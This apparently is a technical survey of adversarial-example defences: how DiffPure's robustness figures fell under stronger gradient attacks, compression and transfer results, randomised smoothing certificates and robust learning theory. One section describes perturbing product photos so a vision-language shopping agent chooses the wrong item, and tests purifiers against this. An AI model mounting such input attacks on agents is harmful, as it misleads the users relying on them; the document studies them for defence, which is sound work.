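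One test used the same t* of 0.125 against three kinds of attack. DiffPure reached 70.0% accuracy against l-infinity attacks, 70.9% against l2 attacks and 55.0% against StAdv, which is about 40, 36 and 9 points higher than self-bounded perceptual adversarial training. These results relied on the same kind of approximate gradients as the 70.64% figure, so they are probably too high as well.

Nie and colleagues' own findings limit the claim in two ways. The best t* ranged from 0.075 to 0.15 depending on the kind of perturbation, so a defender who knows the perturbation set can tune DiffPure better than one who doesn't. DiffPure also cannot handle corruptions that alter colours, because diffusion models are sensitive to colour.

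### Why the first gradients were weak

DiffPure takes about 100 denoising steps on CIFAR-10, and each one runs a large network. An attacker who computes a gradient through all of them in the ordinary way has to store the network's internal values at every step. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, could fit at most 20 steps into 40 gigabytes of memory. According to *DiffAttack* (2023), attackers also have to deal with the randomness of the defence and with gradients that vanish or explode over a long computation.

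Many evaluations avoided the problem by using BPDA, but DiffPure changes too much of an image's fine detail for that approximation to work well. DiffPure's accuracy under BPDA was 81.45%.

Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which needs very little memory. It starts from the purified image and solves a second equation backwards, reconstructing the intermediate images and building up the gradient. This gradient is exact in theory, but a computer solves the equation in finite steps, which introduces small errors. These can make the reconstructed images drift away from the actual intermediate images, so the attacker gets a gradient for a slightly different computation from the one that purified the image.

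Lee and Kim's alternative, the surrogate process, removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, longer steps. An attacker can compute ordinary gradients through this shorter process and use them against the full defence. These gradients are also approximate, but they were much more effective than the adjoint ones. They were still in common use two years later, when *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) used them in all its experiments.

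In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) computed exact gradients by checkpointing. Their attack saves only the image and the random noise at each step. To find the gradient, it works backwards, rerunning each step from its saved image, so the graphics card holds only one step's internal values at a time. Repeating the steps roughly doubles the computing time. Attacking DiffPure took about 18 minutes per image, and one experiment took nine days.

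### From 70.64% to 42.75%

The table shows DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity budget of 8/255. All results use the same classifier architecture. PGD and APGD, a version of PGD from AutoAttack, both used EOT with 20 runs of the defence.

| Evaluation | Gradients | Attack | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint | AutoAttack | 70.64 |
| Lee and Kim | Adjoint | PGD | 74.38 |
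| Lee and Kim | Surrogate | AutoAttack | 63.60 |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate | PGD | 46.84 |
| Du and colleagues, one purification | Exact | APGD | 45.69 |
| Du and colleagues, average of 50 | Exact | APGD | 42.75 |

Replacing the adjoint gradients caused the largest drop, lowering DiffPure's accuracy under PGD by 27.5 points. In their own test, Du and colleagues also found that the adjoint attack was weak. On 100 images, it lowered accuracy only from 93.33% to 91.67% when they averaged 50 purifications.

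DiffPure's accuracy was almost 17 percentage points higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, even though AutoAttack is usually the stronger test. Lee and Kim note that AutoAttack may not suit randomised defences, and they recommend PGD with EOT, using exact gradients where memory allows and the surrogate process otherwise.

The drop from 46.84% to 45.69% means little by itself, because both tests used only about 510 images and each figure has a standard error of about two points. A comparison on the same images gives a better idea of how much exact gradients strengthen the attack. Averaged over 50 purifications, accuracy was 50.59% under Lee and Kim's surrogate attack and 41.76% under exact gradients, both with PGD. This comparison is also imperfect, because the surrogate version of the defence had a lower clean accuracy (87.06% compared with 93.33%).

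Attacks using exact gradients similarly reduced DiffPure's accuracy on ImageNet. With a ResNet-50 classifier and a budget of 4/255, Nie and colleagues had reported 40.93% accuracy, but Du and colleagues measured 22%, though on only 100 images. For l2 changes of up to 0.5 on CIFAR-10, however, DiffPure's accuracy with 50 purifications was 77.65%, close to the original 78.58%. That budget is less than a third of the l2 distance that an l-infinity budget of 8/255 allows.

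DiffPure's robust accuracy against l-infinity perturbations is 42.75%, about the same as that of Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network. DiffPure has higher clean accuracy, and its designers didn't have to choose a perturbation set for training. But it is slow, and its robust accuracy is far below the 73.71% of the leading adversarially trained network.

Testing against weak attacks had also led to poor design choices. GDMP, another diffusion purifier, pulls the image towards the input during the reverse process to preserve its content. Under BPDA, this guidance made almost no difference to accuracy (75.59% with it and 75.23% without). Under surrogate gradients, it reduced accuracy from 38.44% to 24.06%, and a different form of guidance reduced it to 6.88%. The guidance can restore the perturbation because the input is the altered image.

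Nie and colleagues also reported that placing DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained classifier improved robustness. But when Lee and Kim added a diffusion purifier to such a classifier, its score fell from 69.03% to 58.24%.

### Why randomness makes the score depend on the protocol

DiffPure adds different noise each time it runs, so the classifier may label the same altered image correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Du and colleagues attacked the same 60 images three times. With one purification per image, accuracy was 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33%. With 50 purifications per image, it ranged only from 55.00% to 58.33%.

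Averaging changes the defence as well as the measurement, because it favours whichever answer is more common. If each purification of an image has a 40% chance of leading to the right class and otherwise leads to one particular wrong class, a majority vote over 51 runs is right only about 7% of the time. If the chance is 60%, the vote is right about 93% of the time. Averaging can therefore raise or lower robust accuracy, depending on how many images fall above and below 50%. In Du and colleagues' main test, it raised clean accuracy from 89.00% to 93.33% and lowered robust accuracy from 45.69% to 42.75%.

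DiffPure's measured accuracy also depends on when the attack stops. Some evaluations save the first altered image that causes an error, but one unlucky draw of noise may have caused that error. The DiffAttack paper reported that its attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.88%. Du and colleagues ran the same attack, passed the saved images through the purifier 50 more times, and measured 61.57%.

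An average suits a system that combines many purifications into one decision. But if an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly and needs only one error, the relevant measure is whether any attempt succeeds.

When Nie and colleagues removed the fresh noise from the reverse process, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. They thought randomness made the defence more robust, but later results suggest that it mostly made their attack less effective.

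### Newer purifiers and full gradients

Designers of later purifiers have responded by also testing with exact gradients. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) uses a faster diffusion model that needs at most 38 steps, few enough to compute gradients through the whole process. It cleans an ImageNet picture in 1.08 seconds, compared with 4.13 seconds for DiffPure.

NADD adds nearly 50 times as much noise as DiffPure, relative to the image. That much noise would normally destroy the image, so the reverse process also pulls it towards a target at a small random distance from the input. The distance must be large enough to avoid restoring the perturbation and small enough to preserve the class. The pull must also stop before the reverse process ends. When Nguyen and colleagues kept the pull on throughout, robust accuracy fell almost to zero, for the same reason that guidance weakened GDMP.

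*AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a network that rebuilds hidden patches of an image from the visible ones. Perturbations make the rebuilt patches much worse, so the purifier adjusts the image in small steps that reduce the reconstruction error. A second version also fine-tunes the purifier with a classification loss, so its training is no longer independent of the classification task.

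The table compares these purifiers on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. It includes Lee and Kim's own purifier, which adds and removes noise eight times. All figures are percentages, and PGD again used EOT.

| Purifier | Gradients for PGD | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kim, eight cycles | Surrogate | 90.16 | 55.82 | 70.47 |
| Nguyen and colleagues, NADD | Exact | 90.22 | 59.52 | 71.09 |
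| Dou and colleagues, AMRM-Pure | Exact | 92.03 | 50.57 | 64.97 |
| Dou and colleagues, fine-tuned | Exact | 93.11 | 62.13 | 75.83 |

Accuracy is between 11 and 15 points higher under AutoAttack than under PGD in every row, so the PGD column is the tighter upper bound on robust accuracy. The choice of attack can also reverse a comparison. Nguyen and colleagues list an adversarially trained network of the same architecture that scores 66.01% under PGD and 63.38% under AutoAttack. NADD scores almost eight points higher than this network under AutoAttack but more than six points lower under PGD. If each is judged by its lower score, the adversarially trained network is ahead by about four points.

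NADD's "record" 44.23% on ImageNet at 4/255 also needs care. Nguyen and colleagues put the previous best at 42.15% and list both figures as AutoAttack results, but Lee and Kim obtained the 42.15% with PGD and EOT. The strongest adversarially trained network that Reznik and colleagues tested reached 62.3% at the same budget, but NADD is compared only with fairly old ones.

Even tests with exact gradients may overstate AMRM-Pure's robustness. Each cleaning step shifts every value by a fixed amount, using only the sign of the reconstruction error's gradient. Like rounding, taking the sign has no useful derivative. An attack that doesn't replace it with a smoother function therefore computes gradients as if cleaning had left the image unchanged. BPDA makes the same simplification and is weak against DiffPure, so a better-adapted attack might lower AMRM-Pure's scores considerably.

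The other purifiers also have not been tested against attacks designed for them. Nguyen and colleagues leave attacks on NADD's noise and correction steps to future work. They also found that the best settings differ between l-infinity and l2 perturbations, so NADD, like DiffPure, works best when the defender knows the perturbation set. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) criticise Lee and Kim for testing their own purifier only with the attack that had broken DiffPure.

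### Compression that fills in realistic detail

Räber and colleagues studied a related defence, which compresses an image and then classifies the decompressed version. Lossy compression discards fine detail and may remove a perturbation with it. Standard JPEG compression offers almost no protection against an attacker who computes gradients through it. Some newer compression models invent plausible detail to replace what was lost, such as a leaf-like texture on a tree. Räber and colleagues call this property realism, meaning that the output images have the same distribution as natural ones.

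They compared more and less realistic versions of three compression models on ImageNet. The table shows the percentage accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier under the most effective attack they tried.

| Compression model | 4/255, less realistic | 4/255, more realistic | 8/255, less realistic | 8/255, more realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior and HiFiC | 0.98 | 11.83 | 0.02 | 6.65 |
| MRIC | 26.68 | 39.00 | 12.20 | 21.10 |
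| CRDR | 16.30 | 34.50 | 8.60 | 21.18 |

The more realistic version did better every time. MRIC and CRDR have a setting that controls realism within a single network, and accuracy rose steadily as Räber and colleagues increased the realism. This is good evidence that realism makes attacks harder, though the remaining accuracy is low. JPEG's accuracy was 5.19% at 4/255 and 0.24% at 8/255.

Some attacks computed gradients through the compression model, while others used a second network trained to imitate it. Another aimed to distort the decompressed image as much as possible, without using the classifier. Räber and colleagues conclude that gradient masking doesn't explain the results. But they used only ten PGD steps by default, compared with 200 in Lee and Kim's CIFAR-10 tests, and tested MRIC only against PGD. Longer attacks could lower the figures. These compression models are also deterministic,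 so the study doesn't show how much realism contributes to a randomised purifier such as DiffPure.

### Weaknesses that purifiers share

A defender could keep the purifier secret or switch between several at random, as MagNet did without success. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, tested whether an attack on one purifier also works on others. They used PGD and EOT to alter images to defeat one diffusion purifier, then submitted them to eight other defences without querying those defences or adjusting the images further. Five were diffusion purifiers, including DiffPure, and the other three were an averaging filter, Gaussian noise with filtering, and JPEG compression.

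At a budget of 4/255, the attack succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. Wang and colleagues chose a small budget because larger changes can cause errors by spoiling the image. They also left out images that any of the compared systems misclassified before the attack, so ordinary mistakes don't inflate the success rate.

All the purifiers used the same classifier, which helps the attacker. Wang and colleagues argue that the shared classifier alone can't explain the attacks' success, because images made against weak purifiers transferred poorly to stronger diffusion purifiers. The average also includes the three simple defences, which are easy to defeat, so it may overstate how well attacks transfer between diffusion purifiers.

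Even so, the result weakens the case for relying on a secret purifier. An attacker who knows the classifier can develop altered images against a public purifier and expect many of them to work against a private one. Switching randomly between purifiers helps little if the same image defeats most of them.

### Screenshots read by AI agents

Most tests of purifiers use small photographs with one main subject. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, tested them on images that an AI agent uses to decide what to do. Their agent, built on the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B, looked at a web-shop page with five products and chose the one that matched a request. The attacker altered the photo of a wrong product so that the agent would choose it.

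The attacker knew the agent's model but not the purifier, and could change each pixel value by up to 64/255. Changes that large are visible, but two annotators could still recognise the products. The attacker also optimised some of the perturbations to survive the compression and resizing that websites apply to images, and one set of these succeeded on 37 of 60 pages when there was no defence.

A diffusion purifier called Divide-and-Conquer, running in four steps, kept the agent's accuracy on attacked pages at 85.0% and lowered its accuracy on clean pages by 3.0 points. Among simple defences that lowered clean accuracy by no more than that, including JPEG compression, added noise and fewer brightness levels, the best kept accuracy on attacked pages at 40.0%. Stronger JPEG compression reached 68.3% but lowered clean accuracy by 7.5 points. These figures are imprecise because there were only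 60 attacked pages, and the 95% interval for the purifier runs from 76.7% to 92.5%, but the gap between 85.0% and 40.0% is too large to be due to chance.

Divide-and-Conquer normally adds more noise to the parts of an image that seem most important. On the web-shop pages, this gave no more robustness than using a single noise level for the whole image.

Resolution mattered much more. Diffusion purifiers usually shrink an image to a fixed size, here 256 by 256 pixels, which can make small text unreadable. When the agent had to answer questions about text in photographs, shrinking the images reduced clean accuracy by 35.7 points. The loss was 4.0 points when Lin and colleagues instead cleaned overlapping tiles at the original resolution. A purifier can therefore make an agent much worse at reading even if it hardly affects the classification of ordinary photographs.

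The accuracy of the simple defences also depended heavily on what the attacker expected. On the text photographs, at a budget of 8/255, one version of JPEG kept accuracy at 70.6% against attacks hardened for milder compression. Adding an attack hardened for a range of settings that included the defender's reduced this to 58.5%.

The purifier's 85.0% likewise applies only to attackers who don't know about the purifier. Lin and colleagues treat attackers who optimise through the defence as a separate test, and list robustness to them as a requirement for any purifier that protects an agent.

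## Randomised smoothing: a guarantee against every attack within a radius

DiffPure's measured robust accuracy kept falling as attacks improved. A certificate avoids this problem because it is a proof that no change within a stated set alters the prediction on a given image. It therefore holds against every attack within that set, including attacks not yet invented and attacks by someone who knows how the defence works. The defender still has to choose the set in advance.

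Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly, with a certificate covering every change of size up to r. Robust accuracy against those changes cannot be lower than certified accuracy.

Randomised smoothing is the most widely used way to certify large networks. Its standard form comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) and turns any classifier into one with a certified l2 radius around each image.

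### A vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing builds a smoothed classifier from an ordinary one, called the base classifier. To classify an image, the smoothed classifier makes many copies, adds different Gaussian noise to each, runs the base classifier on all of them and returns the most common class. The noise has standard deviation σ in every pixel value and is usually much larger than the perturbations it protects against.

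Suppose the base classifier returns the winning class with probability p, where p is more than one half. Cohen and colleagues prove that the smoothed classifier returns the same class after any change with an l2 length below

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of the standard normal distribution lies. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64. Raising p to 0.99 increases the radius to about 1.16.

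This formula assumes one rival class gets all the remaining votes. If the runner-up has a smaller probability q, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). In the example, a runner-up with 5% of the votes would raise the radius from 0.64 to 0.73.

The proof holds for a base classifier of any size or architecture, even one that is easy to fool. The guarantee applies only to the vote, whose majority class does not change within R. This is stronger than Pinot and colleagues' guarantee for randomised classifiers, which limits how much the chance of an error can rise in a single noisy prediction.

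### Why the vote cannot change

Cohen and colleagues outline the proof for two classes, A and B. Adding a perturbation δ to an image shifts its cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so most of the votes should stay the same.

The defender knows only that the base classifier returns A on a share p of the original cloud. The proof therefore looks for the worst base classifier that fits this fact, the one that returns A least often on the shifted cloud. By an argument similar to the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests, this classifier has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ, with all of B on the side that the cloud moves towards. After the shift, it returns A with probability

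Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

In the example, a perturbation of length 0.5 can reduce A's share of the votes from 90% to 61% at worst, so A still wins. At a length of 0.64, the share can fall to 50%, and A may lose. These limits apply to every base classifier with the same p.

R is the largest radius that can be proved from σ and p alone, because any longer perturbation changes the vote of some base classifier with the same p. A particular network may still be robust well beyond R. R is always the exact distance to the decision boundary only when the base classifier is linear.

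A defender can also certify an image that an attacker may already have altered. If the certified radius around the received image is larger than the perturbation, the original image lies within that radius and gets the same class.

### Estimating the vote

For a deep network, nobody can compute p exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate.
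2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often the candidate appears.
3. Compute a lower bound on p that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the candidate and the radius that the bound gives. Otherwise, abstain.

If the candidate appears 90,000 times, the lower bound is about 0.897, which reduces the radius in the example from 0.64 to 0.63. Sampling matters more for large radii. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same class, the bound is slightly below 1, so the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ. With 10,000 copies, the limit is about 3.2σ. Certified accuracy therefore drops to zero at a fixed radius for each noise level.

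The certificate applies to the exact vote, which a working system can only estimate from a sample of noisy copies of the image. An attacker who stays within the radius can still make the vote nearly even, and the system will then often abstain. The sampling guarantee also holds only if the attacker can't predict the noise when choosing the image.

### From l2 changes to l-infinity changes

Most of the attacks discussed so far limit the change to each pixel value instead of the l2 distance. If an image has d values and each changes by at most ε, the l2 length of the change is at most ε√d. An l2 radius of R therefore covers every l-infinity change of up to R/√d.

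For a CIFAR-10 image, √3,072 is about 55, so the radius of 0.64 covers l-infinity changes of about 3/255. An ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the same radius covers only about 0.4/255, less than one brightness level. To cover the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 with p at 0.9, σ would need to be about 4.7, nearly five times the full range from black to white.

A different kind of noise would not help much. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, studied noise drawn independently from the same symmetric distribution for every pixel value. They proved that the largest l-infinity radius it can certify shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, just as with Gaussian noise. In the example, their upper limit is about 5.1/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.7/255 for ImageNet, less than twice what Gaussian noise gives.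 Uniform noise does much worse, although it might seem a natural match for l-infinity changes. With the same standard deviation, it cannot certify more than 0.14/255 on CIFAR-10.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, dropped the condition that the noise be independent. They proved that the noise variance must grow at least in proportion to d for 99% of the pixels, so the noise eventually obscures the image.

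These results apply to guarantees that must hold for every possible base classifier, so a method that used more information about a particular network could do better. Larger images also tolerate more noise. Cohen and colleagues point out that a picture at 224 by 224 pixels can remain recognisable under noise that would ruin it at 56 by 56, because neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same information. If σ could grow with √d, the l-infinity guarantee would not shrink, but researchers have mostly used the same noise levels, from 0.25 to 1.0, for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

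### Certifying an existing classifier

Smoothing gives a useful radius only if the base classifier is accurate on noisy images, and ordinary classifiers are not. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained theirs on such images. They certified 49% of ImageNet test images at an l2 radius of 0.5, which is large enough to change 1,000 pixel values by four brightness levels each.

In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) left the classifier unchanged and placed a denoiser in front of it. The guarantee still holds because the proof allows any base classifier, including a denoiser and classifier combined. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a certified accuracy of 4% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5. Adding the denoiser raised this to 33%, or to 31% when the denoiser was trained on substitute networks without access to the classifier's gradients. The paper also used the method to certify predictions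 from four commercial image-recognition services.

Denoisers usually learn to reproduce the clean image. On CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues got better results by training the denoiser so that the classifier gave the denoised image the same class as the clean one.

This defence resembles MagNet and the other filters that adaptive attacks broke, but its denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise that the defender added. It can leave the attacker's perturbation in place. An attacker may be able to fool the denoiser on some noisy copies, but the proof already allows for this because it assumes the worst base classifier.

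*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) replaced the specially trained denoiser with a public diffusion model. Using a public classifier and no further training, the researchers certified 71.1% of 1,000 ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5. The best earlier result was 57%.

They ran the diffusion model for only one step. DiffPure's many steps produce sharper pictures, but each step adds fresh noise, and the model fills in what the noise destroys, sometimes with details from another class. A single step gives a blurry picture that is more faithful to the original. Their experiments also suggest that diffusion models denoise well because they are trained on a wide range of noise levels. On CIFAR-10 images with noise of 0.5, a classifier was 72.3% accurate when the denoiser had been trained on the full range and 60.1% accurate when it had been trained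 only on that level.

At a radius of 3.0, however, Carlini and colleagues certified only 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for the best specially trained method. They suspect that the diffusion model adds too much false detail when the noise is heavy. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by searching for noise that the diffusion model removes badly and training the classifier on the resulting images. This method reached 74% at a radius of 0.5 and 29% at 3.0, but the test used only 100 ImageNet images, so the 74% has a standard error of more than four points.

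### Choosing the noise for each image

More noise allows larger radii but makes images harder to classify. On CIFAR-10, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, certified 57.0% of images at a radius of 0.5 with the noise level σ at 0.25, but none at a radius of 1.0. With σ at 1.0, they certified 32.2% at a radius of 0.5 and 19.3% at a radius of 1.0.

In their own method, Sun and colleagues use one smoothed network to choose a noise level for each image and another to classify the image with that noise. An attacker might try to change the choice of noise, so the method certifies that choice too, and the final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii. The chances of a sampling error add up, so they divide the usual 0.1% between the two certificates. They also formalised their proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics.

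The result is one classifier that works at both small and large radii, but it does not beat the best fixed noise level at every radius. On ImageNet, it certified 60.6% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 48.0% at 1.0. In the same paper, Carlini and colleagues' method with σ fixed at 0.5 certified more images at those radii (64.4% and 52.4%), but none at a radius of 2.0, where the new method certified 17.0%.

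### Certificates without random noise

Other certificates don't use sampling, so they carry no risk of sampling error. Bound propagation calculates, layer by layer, the range of values that each unit in a network could take for any allowed image. If the predicted class has the highest score even in the worst case, the prediction is certified. This works directly with l-infinity budgets, but the ranges are often too wide. If a unit subtracts one value from another and both lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the method assigns it a range from −0.2 to 0.2, although the two values may always rise and fall together. Such overestimates accumulate over many layers, and in 2019 Cohen and colleagues knew of no such method that worked on ImageNet.

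A Lipschitz certificate instead limits how fast the whole network's output can change. If a two-class score is 0.8 and can change by at most K times the l2 distance the image moves, the prediction is safe within a radius of 0.8/K. The limits for the separate layers multiply, so ten layers that could each double a distance give a K of 1,024 and a radius of less than 0.001. Designers therefore build networks from layers that cannot increase distances. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a certificate then requires only one run of the network.

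Sun and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that methods without sampling scale poorly to large models. A month later, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained a Lipschitz network with two billion parameters. It certified 22.4% of ImageNet images at a radius of 1.0, eight percentage points more than the best earlier Lipschitz network but far fewer than smoothing does. The method does much better at very small radii. Another network from the paper, trained on CIFAR-10 with extra synthetic images, certified 81.7% of images at an l2 radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), with a clean accuracy of 92.7%.

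### Certified accuracy beside attack-tested accuracy

The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet (in per cent) at four l2 radii. The classifier or noise level can differ between radii, except in Sun and colleagues' results. A dash means the paper gives no result for that radius.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49 | 37 | 19 | 12 |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
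| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74 | 64 | 40 | 29 |
| Sun and colleagues, 2025 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 17.0 | – |
| Hu and colleagues, 2026 | – | 22.4 | – | – |

The best attack-tested results are for l-infinity changes, so the radii must be converted for a fair comparison. An l2 radius of 1.75 on CIFAR-10 covers every l-infinity change of up to 8/255. Sun and colleagues certify 8.83% of images at that radius, while the leading network on RobustBench scores 73.71% under attack at 8/255. On ImageNet, covering l-infinity changes of up to 4/255 would take an l2 radius of about 6.1, twice the largest in the table. Adversarially trained networks tested by Reznik and colleagues kept up to 62.3% accuracy under AutoAttack for changes of that size. Hedayatnia and colleagues' 29% is for a radius of 3.0, which covers l-infinity changes of just under 2/255.

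Smoothed classifiers aren't necessarily easy to attack, despite these gaps. Certified figures can understate robust accuracy and attack tests can overstate it, so the true values could be closer together. Converting between distances also accounts for much of the difference. For l2 changes of up to 0.5 on CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% after fine-tuning the classifier, and DiffPure kept 77.65% accuracy under attacks with exact gradients. The defences differ, but both clean images with a diffusion model, and here the certified figure is only 12 points lower.

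### The cost of a prediction

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image with 100,000 noisy copies. Sun and colleagues needed about 14 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for standard smoothing with 10,000 copies, and 23 seconds for their own method. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) still describes tens or hundreds of thousands of copies as typical.

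A prediction without a radius takes much less computation. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but it abstained on 12% of ordinary images, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification that is nearly ten times faster. Its method calculates how noise passes through a linear approximation of the network near the image. On CIFAR-10, the paper reports 81.0% certified accuracy at an l1 radius of 3.0, compared with 29.2% for an earlier method. Because the network is not linear, the certificate is a guarantee in the usual sense only if the calculation also accounts for the approximation error.

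### What the certificate does not cover

Smoothing requires the defender to specify a perturbation set, but not to know how an attacker will search it. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, point out that the defender needs to know the set even when making predictions, because the noise has to suit it. Gaussian noise, for example, suits l2 changes. Researchers have extended smoothing to other distances and to geometric changes such as rotations, but each extension also requires a specified set.

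The certificate does not cover changes outside the radius. A sticker that turns a black 10×10-pixel square white covers only 0.2% of a 224×224 ImageNet image, but the change has an l2 length of about 17, far beyond every radius in the table. The smoothed classifier's prediction might still stay the same, but only a test or a different certificate could provide evidence of that.

A certificate also guarantees only that the prediction is stable within the radius, so the prediction can still be wrong. Certified accuracy excludes stable errors by checking predictions against the test set's labels, but someone classifying a new photograph has only the predicted class and the radius.

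## Learning when the set of possible changes is unknown

Randomised smoothing and adversarial training both require the defender to choose a perturbation set first. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) calls committing to one type of change a major drawback, because it is unrealistic to assume the type is known in advance. Montasser and colleagues asked what a learner can guarantee without being given the set.

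Some limit on the changes must still exist, since only a constant classifier could withstand all of them. The learner therefore has to find out about the set through attacks. Montasser and colleagues study three forms of access:

- A perfect attack oracle takes a classifier and a labelled example. It either confirms that the classifier is right under every allowed change to the example or returns a change that causes an error. The goal is low error under every change in the set.
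- An imperfect attacker, such as PGD, also looks for errors but may miss some. The goal is low error against future attacks by the same attacker.
- A live attacker knows the current classifier and attacks it while it is in use. After each successful attack, the learner sees the altered input and its correct label and can update the classifier. The goal is to limit the total number of successes.

Whoever builds a perfect oracle must still know the set of possible changes, because they have to program it into the oracle. Such an oracle is also generally intractable, since it would have to find an error whenever one exists.

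### Two measures of a hypothesis class

The guarantees depend on the hypothesis class, which is the collection of rules the learner chooses from, such as every network with a given architecture. When there are only two labels, two numbers measure how flexible the class is.

The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. If it is 3, the rules can produce all eight combinations of labels for some set of three inputs. Ordinary learning from random examples is possible exactly when the VC dimension is finite.

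The Littlestone dimension is defined by a harder game, in which an opponent presents inputs one at a time, the learner guesses each label, and the opponent then announces the correct one. The opponent can declare every guess wrong, as long as some rule in the hypothesis class agrees with all the announced labels. The dimension is the largest number of mistakes the opponent can force on the best possible learner. A hypothesis class is online learnable when this number is finite.

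The main theorem is that a learner whose only knowledge of the perturbation set comes from a perfect oracle can robustly learn a hypothesis class exactly when the class is online learnable. "Robustly learn" means that some fixed number of examples and oracle queries is enough for any data distribution and any perturbation set.

A learner that knows the set of possible changes can learn any hypothesis class with a finite VC dimension. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that such a learner needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning does. Classes with a finite VC dimension but an infinite Littlestone dimension are therefore learnable only when the set is known.

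### Correcting mistakes in cycles

The simplest algorithm, CycleRobust, uses an online learner, a procedure that plays the game above with as few mistakes as possible:

1. Take the online learner's first rule.
2. Go through the training examples and ask the oracle about each one.
3. If the oracle returns an altered input that causes an error, give the online learner that input with the correct label, and continue with its new rule.
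4. Stop after a full pass without errors.

Suppose the Littlestone dimension is 10 and some rule in the hypothesis class is right under every allowed change. The online learner then needs at most 10 corrections. With 1,000 training examples, it makes at most 10 passes that contain a correction and one final pass with no errors, so 11,000 queries are enough.

The final rule also works on new data. It depends on at most ten of the training examples, the ones that led to corrections, and the rest serve as a kind of test set. If d is the Littlestone dimension and m is the number of examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

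robust error ≤ 2/(m − 2d) · (d · ln 4 + ln(1/δ))

For 1,000 examples, a dimension of 10 and 95% confidence, the limit is about 3.4%.

Montasser and colleagues also give an algorithm that needs a number of examples independent of the Littlestone dimension, but it can require exponentially more queries. It returns a majority vote of several rules, and this vote may lie outside the hypothesis class. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) explains that this is sometimes necessary, because for some hypothesis classes with a VC dimension of 1, no learner that must return a rule from the class can learn robustly.

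These figures are far from practical for image classifiers. A network with 10 million parameters of 32 bits each has at most 2^320,000,000 possible settings. The Littlestone dimension can't exceed the base-2 logarithm of the number of rules, so here it is at most 320 million. With that value, the error limit above would guarantee nothing without more than 640 million training examples. The true dimension may be lower, but the learner would still need a perfect oracle.

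### The example of thresholds

A threshold rule labels every point up to some cut as positive and every later point as negative. The class of threshold rules has VC dimension 1, because no threshold rule can label an earlier point negative and a later one positive.

With 1,023 ordered points, there are 1,024 possible cuts. The opponent asks about the middle point and declares the learner's guess wrong, which leaves 511 undecided points on one side. The next question leaves 255, and so on. The opponent can force ten mistakes before only one cut remains, so the Littlestone dimension is 10.

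Montasser and colleagues turn this game into a robust learning problem with only two examples, the first point (labelled positive) and the last point (labelled negative). An attacker can change the first example into any point before a hidden cut and the last into any point after the cut. A threshold rule that cuts anywhere else fails on one of the two examples, so its robust error is 50%.

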